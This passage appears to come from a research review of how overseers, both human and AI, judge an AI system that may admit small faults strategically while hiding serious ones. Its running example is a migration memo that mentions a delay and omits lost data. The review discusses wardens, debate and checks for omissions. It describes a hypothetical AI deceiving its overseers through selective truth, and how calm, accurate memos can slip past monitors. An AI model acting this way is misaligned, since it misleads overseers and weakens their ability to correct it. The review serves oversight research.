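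The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about, and the assistant was right about it roughly half the time. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question after talking to it.

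| Students | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the right answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied much less on an assistant with a bad record. Students who did not learn them relied on the bad assistant about as much as on the good one. (The difference in the last row is within chance.)

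Students resisted some false claims even before they received any feedback. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, an assistant that disagreed with the student persuaded the student 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. But students who resisted a false claim did not become more wary of the assistant that made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An overseer could likewise reject a poor argument in one memo and trust the next memo as much as before.

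Resistance to false claims also depended on how sure people were of their own answers. The researchers estimate that, across the four experiments, being right gave the assistant an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90 per cent sure, but only about one point with people who were 50 per cent sure. People mostly consult an AI system about things they don't know, and the overseers know very little about the state of the database.

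The table shows that an assistant that had told the truth four times could talk 67 per cent of students out of a correct answer, even though their average confidence in it had been 95 per cent. This is worrying for concessions because a strategic AI system could build the same kind of record with admissions that turn out to be true.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants learned the right answers. In the final conversation, 90 per cent of people accepted the AI's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to generalise more from an AI's record than from a person's, perhaps because they expect software to behave consistently. They would be wrong to expect this of a system that is accurate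 about small matters in order to mislead them about a large one.

### Catching the AI in the act

People may learn more when they have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024) or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

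People working alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. With Claude's advice, people got 82 per cent right when it argued for the correct answer and 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. They became harder to deceive as the quiz went on. The share who gave the wrong answer Claude recommended fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the tenth. Claude did not become reliably less successful at arguing for right answers. A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, had similar results.

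This looks like discernment, and is more encouraging than the results for students in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback. This quiz was longer and paid for accuracy, and the same persuader gave both good and bad advice, which may have made the bad advice easier to notice. But the improvement was slow, and people still followed Claude to the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time on average.

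Liu and colleagues also found that people agreed with Claude less after they appeared to catch it out, meaning that they stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. Agreement dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. That figure includes questions on which Claude was right, so part of the drop may come from people rejecting good advice. Catching a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0 against 59.1 per cent).

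The overseers can't catch the AI system this way, because the memo contains no false statement. These experiments mostly test lies, so they provide little evidence about selective truth. When Jones and colleagues classified persuaders' statements in 3,563 conversations, they found only 51 conversations with misleading statements but no false ones. Human coders agreed less often about which statements were misleading than about any other category, which suggests that overseers would struggle to spot a misleading memo even if they were looking for one.

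### Distrusting an AI and following it anyway

People can distrust an AI and still do what it suggests. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow an assistant's advice in real life. The assistant that had always been wrong averaged 2.5 out of seven, yet 61 per cent had just accepted its answer to the fifth question.

The gap is smaller than it looks. Students barely had a view on the fifth question, and the researchers estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched answers by chance. Students also gave their ratings after learning whether the assistant's final answer was right. The assistant still persuaded more people than chance would explain. In the second experiment, too, students correctly judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but followed the two equally often.

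Experience with AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an AI assistant then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. Between 54 and 60 per cent of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to side with it.

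The researchers offer two untested explanations. These people may have overrated their own ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used its advice without thinking much of its competence. The scenario had no correct answer, so siding with the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. Still, a company that chooses overseers for their knowledge of AI shouldn't assume that the overseers' scepticism will affect their decisions.

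General trust in AI did not predict who would change their minds in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 130 people judged two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then read ChatGPT's argument against their judgment. About a third switched sides on each dilemma, and people with low confidence in their first judgment were more likely to switch.

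People also don't reliably become more suspicious when they hear more falsehoods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people talked about political issues with AI systems or human persuaders, including champion debaters. How strongly they felt the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A company that surveyed its overseers about their trust in the AI system would therefore learn little about whether they follow it or whether they should.

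Even people who know that an AI has been wrong may not know why. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the always-wrong assistant had made honest errors, and how likely it was that it had been instructed to mislead. The average answers were nearly the same (5.7 and 5.9 out of seven). The cause matters because an overseer who sees an honest mistake will just correct it, while one who suspects an attempt to mislead will also look for what the AI has left out.

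### When an AI mentions the other side

Few experiments have tested two-sided messages from an AI. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test, and used a Chinese online panel. The 543 participants read the false claim that pregnant women should not have a flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The correction either gave only evidence that the vaccine was safe (one-sided) or first acknowledged common worries about the vaccine and then rebutted them (two-sided). The researchers attributed it to DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to an unnamed online source. Participants then rated from one to seven how strongly they believed the vaccine was safe in pregnancy.

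| Stated source | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unnamed | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Two-sided corrections were slightly more convincing on average. The gain looks largest for DeepSeek, but the differences between sources could be due to chance. These results show no sign that people distrust a two-sided message because it comes from an AI, or that they give the AI extra credit for it.

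The experiment covered one topic and measured belief with a single question. Every correction was true, so the experiment can't show whether people would have responded differently to a misleading one. Xu and colleagues also tested only messages that raised other people's worries and then rebutted them. Acknowledging that some patients are nervous about a vaccine is easier than admitting a fault in one's own work, as in the memo.

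The assistants in Jones and colleagues' experiments often did something similar without being told to. In about half of all conversations, the persuader acknowledged the other person's view, for example by calling it a common thought, before arguing against it. AI assistants did this more often when defending a wrong answer, so the acknowledgment was, if anything, a sign that the answer was wrong.

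Acknowledging the other view did not seem to help the assistants. Those that did so won less often, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the person had argued back and for the assistant's other tactics. Assistants may acknowledge objections more when they are already losing.

The assistant gave up its assigned answer altogether in 8 per cent of conversations in which it was defending a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which it was defending a right one. When it gave in, people could be almost certain that its answer had been wrong. Giving in was good evidence partly because the assistant usually lost the argument by doing so, whereas the AI system loses very little by admitting a three-week delay. This sign may be disappearing, since GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations in the fourth experiment.

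### Caveats and admitted doubts

An AI that says it is unsure seems to lose influence, unlike a salesperson who admits that a laptop comes in poor packaging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier finding that hedged answers made users less confident in an AI and less likely to accept its answers, without making their decisions more accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI search engine lowered both trust and agreement when it expressed its own uncertainty.

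Other evidence suggests that hedging makes little difference. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, persuaders who used more words like "maybe" were no more or less successful, while those who used more words like "completely" did better. A strategic AI system might therefore do best to state its conclusion firmly and admit one specific, harmless fault.

The effect of a caveat also depends on its form. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people where an AI's answer was uncertain. Marking uncertainty in individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less.

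People who saw those markings may have relied on the AI's account of its own weak points instead of checking for themselves. Overseers who read in the memo that the migration will be three weeks late might likewise assume that the AI system has already looked for problems and reported what it found, and never ask for the test results.

### The warning nobody seems to have tested

No known study, including these, has told people that an AI's concessions might be strategic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest, but their notice warned people about facts, evidence and expert opinions, not admitted weaknesses.

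Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result may not carry over to concessions. People who know that a chatbot is meant to change their minds can look for flaws in what it says, and many of the participants reported doing so. An overseer who looked for flaws in the sentence about the delay would find none. A useful warning would have to explain that even a true admission can be a reason to ask what has been left out.

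Researchers could test such a warning by adding a line to the notice saying that the chatbot may admit small faults to seem frank. They would also have to vary whether the chatbot was hiding a serious problem, to see whether the warning helped people tell when it was hiding one or only made them more suspicious.

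## What could help overseers judge an AI that may concede strategically?

Overseers would probably gain more from outside help and a fixed routine for finding omissions than from another warning to be careful. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, including a second AI that gives private advice and a debate between two AIs. Some improved people's decisions, but none of the experiments involved strategic concessions.

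A remedy can also seem to work when it has only made people more suspicious. Suppose overseers review 100 sound plans and 100 seriously flawed ones.

| Overseers | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 80 | 30 | 150 |
| More suspicious | 60 | 13 | 147 |
| Better at telling plans apart | 80 | 13 | 167 |

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell sound plans from flawed ones. The criterion is how much sign of trouble they need before they reject a plan, or in other words how ready they are to say yes. The usual measure of sensitivity is

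*d′* = *z*(share of sound plans approved) − *z*(share of flawed plans approved)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. It is about 1.4 for the overseers before any help and still about 1.4 for the suspicious ones, who approve fewer flawed plans only because they approve fewer plans of every kind. For overseers who have become better at telling plans apart, it is about 2.0. Only that change is a gain in discernment.

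### A second AI system that gives private advice

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", an AI system that follows a conversation between a person and another AI system. When the warden detects manipulation, it sends the person a private note. It can't block or change the other system's messages.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. They talked to an AI adviser before each decision. Two of each person's advisers were helpful and two had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the adviser a high fee. Only some participants had a warden.

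The warden reduced how often advisers with a hidden goal got their way from 65.4 per cent to 30.4 per cent. It also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with a helpful adviser. This suggests that it made people more discerning as well as somewhat more suspicious. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these figures imply that a warden prevents more mistakes than it causes when more than about one adviser in five has a hidden goal.

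Some of the false alarms are worrying for honest systems. When a helpful adviser raised doubts about the job candidate a participant preferred, the warden flagged this as an attempt to overturn the participant's decision. It flagged another helpful adviser for "highlighting obstacles" to a risky business plan. An honest adviser ought to mention such problems. A warden reading an honest memo about the migration might likewise treat the admitted delay as a manoeuvre.

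Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI systems made the decisions. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the adviser. A warden that explained its concerns cut the adviser's success rate by 23 points more than one that could only send a fixed notice of risk. These results are encouraging for overseeing a system more capable than the available warden, but the simulated decision-makers followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

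The warden had instructions to look for tactics such as false urgency and guilt, and to stay silent when a request seemed routine. The migration memo is calm and accurate, so this warden would probably have nothing to report. To help with the lost data, it would need to see the test results and have instructions to compare them with the memo.

### An opposing advocate

In theory, advisers with opposed interests can help a listener who doesn't know how far to discount either of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a debate between two AI systems would lead people to the truth even if they started with a false belief.

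The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each of the 92 participants first answered a general question, for example whether such aircraft had ever existed. They then chose between a true and a false statement about a detail, such as American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement.

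| General belief at the start | People | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The overall gain was statistically reliable, but the gains within each group were not. About 21 per cent of people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and about 4 per cent switched the other way, so debate raised accuracy rather than just making people doubt everything. But 57.6 per cent accuracy is not much better than chance, and people who started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy started below 50 per cent because the researchers had balanced the sample between correct and false beliefs and written false statements that fitted the false beliefs.

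Another 80 people heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy barely changed (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Overseers who have only the memo are in a similar position.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In other tests, the researchers told the judges to hold a correct or a false belief. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably in these tests but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse when its assigned belief was false.

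Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. The migration's overseers lack information, so debate could help them, but only if the opposing system has seen the test results. The experiment also gave the debaters little opportunity to concede, because each had to keep to its assigned line of argument.

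When the researchers combined people's answers in groups of three and gave confident answers more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. In another experiment, people who discussed the debate with one another became more confident but no more accurate (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it). Companies with several overseers might therefore do well to have each one record a verdict on the memo before they talk to each other.

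### Structured review

A company might instead give its overseers a more thorough way to check what the AI system tells them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried two such methods on people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. The AI's answers were right 75 per cent of the time.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question an OpenAI model from 2023 before answering. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 69 per cent without. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answer every time.

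The arguments helped when the model's answer was wrong and did not seem to do harm when it was right. That looks like better discernment, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Many people who overcame a wrong answer did so by getting the model to contradict itself or by combining information from different replies, but the memo contains no contradictions to find.

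The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, reading an answer from GPT-4 and then researching it for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. Among the people recruited first, those with the list did slightly worse.

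Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. People may have confirmed a few true claims in the answer and then trusted its conclusion more. Overseers could do the same with the memo. Each of the six reasons they verified would make the project seem safer, although none is relevant to lost data.

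The list may have failed because it was a poor one. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions were likely to guide research productively. It also came from the system under review, and people received it together with the answer. A comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73 per cent, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result is a reason to let overseers form their own view before they see the AI system's.

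### When the overseer is an AI system

Many companies now use one AI system to check another's work, so an AI overseer might read the memo before any person does. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such overseers respond when a recommendation comes with an account of the checks behind it. Five AI models judged 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version with one planted error. The researchers varied only the claimed thoroughness of the checks and the labels on the evidence. The models always had access to customer reviews that revealed the error.

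The AI overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the errors whatever the account claimed, so an impressive account did not make them careless. But when the reviews had no labels to show which restaurant they described, the overseers wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the correct recommendations that came without an account and 60 per cent of those that came with a detailed one. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion shifted towards rejection. Some of them seem to have treated every claimed check as something they had to confirm, and rejected the recommendation when they couldn't.

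Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds. Detailed accounts still made three of the five overseers more suspicious, but barely affected the other two, both Claude Opus models. The overseer that reacted most strongly was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence was not a useful way to spot wrongful rejections.

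Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio depends on the overseers having missed few errors to begin with. They could see the evidence against every faulty recommendation, whereas an overseer reading the memo can't see the evidence of lost data. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI overseer would notice a hidden fault, or how it would react to an admitted one. A company could find out by giving its AI overseers plans it knows to be sound and plans it knows to be flawed, then counting the missed errors and false alarms.

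### Listing the drawbacks first

None of these remedies directly addresses what the memo leaves out, and people tend not to allow for omissions without prompting. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving when someone had deliberately withheld information.

The closest test of a procedure for finding omissions comes from medicine, where AI systems draft notes from recorded consultations and other AI systems check the notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took complete notes, then removed a fact from some and added or changed a fact in others. The best of eight versions of the usual check scored the faulty note below the correct version 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 63 per cent of the time when a fact was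 missing (counting ties as half).

Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of the usual check, with few false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts without seeing the note, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both steps in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

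This is a real gain in sensitivity, because the AI flagged far more of the incomplete notes without flagging any more of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues explain that asking whether anything is missing gives the AI nothing to look for, while a list lets it check whether each fact is there. Even the best method missed more than 60 per cent of the incomplete notes.

People may not need the list for quite the same reason. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. But consumer research suggests that a list could help people too, since people who thought about their criteria before evaluating something made less extreme judgments from limited information.

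Before opening the memo, the overseers would list the drawbacks they expect the migration to have. Engineers who have worked on other migrations could help, and so could records of past projects. The AI system should not write the list. The overseers would then compare the list with the memo.

| Expected drawback | What the memo says about it | What the overseers do |
|---|---|---|
| Late finish | Three weeks late | Count the delay, but give no extra trust for admitting it |
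| Lost or damaged records | Nothing | Ask for the test results |
| Other software that stops working | Nothing | Ask which programs the system has tried |
| Higher running costs | Costs will be lower | Check the bills |

If the memo admitted a serious drawback that was not on the list and that the overseers could not easily have found, they would have more reason to trust it than the delay gives them.

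Nobody has tested this procedure on overseers reading an AI system's memo. The step of listing faults before reading is an inference from AI systems checking medical notes. Those systems had a full transcript, but the overseers have no record like that of the migration, so they can list only the faults they think of. The guidance on how much to trust each admission is also an inference, from the economics of advice.

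### Asking what was left out

Some evidence from human negotiations supports asking directly about gaps. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) studied negotiations within 74 pairs of people. Direct questions were particularly effective at preventing lies of omission, but they may have led to more outright lies.

That could still be a good trade for the overseers, because an omission is easier to excuse than a lie. If they ask about lost data and the AI system denies having found any, the test records can disprove the denial.

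The wording of the question matters too. *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) found that people in job recruitment meetings disclosed more undesirable information when a question assumed there was a problem than when it was general or assumed there was none. The AI system could answer a general question, such as "Is there anything else we should know?", with another harmless fault. That is harder to do with a question that assumes a problem, such as "Which records failed the tests, and what happened to them?"

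Applying these findings to AI systems is an inference. A question that assumes a problem might also lead an AI system that tends to say what people want to hear to report a fault that doesn't exist. The overseers should therefore ask for the actual test results, preferably from wherever the company stores them, and use the AI system's answer as a guide to what to look for.

### Would this punish an honest system?

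An honest AI system might seem poorly rewarded for admitting the delay, since its overseers respond with pointed questions and no extra trust. If they also held the admission against the system, they would harm honest systems most, because a strategic one could stop admitting faults.

Blanket distrust would have this effect, and the experiments show that the danger is real. The warden objected to helpful advisers who raised legitimate doubts, and the AI overseers rejected a great deal of correct work. The migration procedure can avoid much of this harm if the overseers judge the project separately from the system. A reported delay should lower their opinion of the project, but not of the system that reported it.

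The overseers should also make the same checks whether or not a memo admits a fault. If they investigated only the memos that did, an AI system could avoid scrutiny by admitting nothing. Routine checks take some of an honest system's time, but they do not make it look guilty, and they let it show that its memo was complete.

A damaging admission deserves credit. If the AI system had reported the lost data without being asked, the overseers might well pause the migration, but they should trust its next report more, because a strategic system would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. Replacing the system for reporting bad news would teach whoever builds or trains the next one that silence is safer.

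Some honest systems will still lose out, as they do in the economists' calculations. The company can measure how often this happens by mixing in memos about completed migrations whose faults it already knows. Some of these memos would hide a serious fault and others would hide nothing. If a new procedure leads overseers to reject both kinds more often by similar amounts, it has probably only made them more suspicious.
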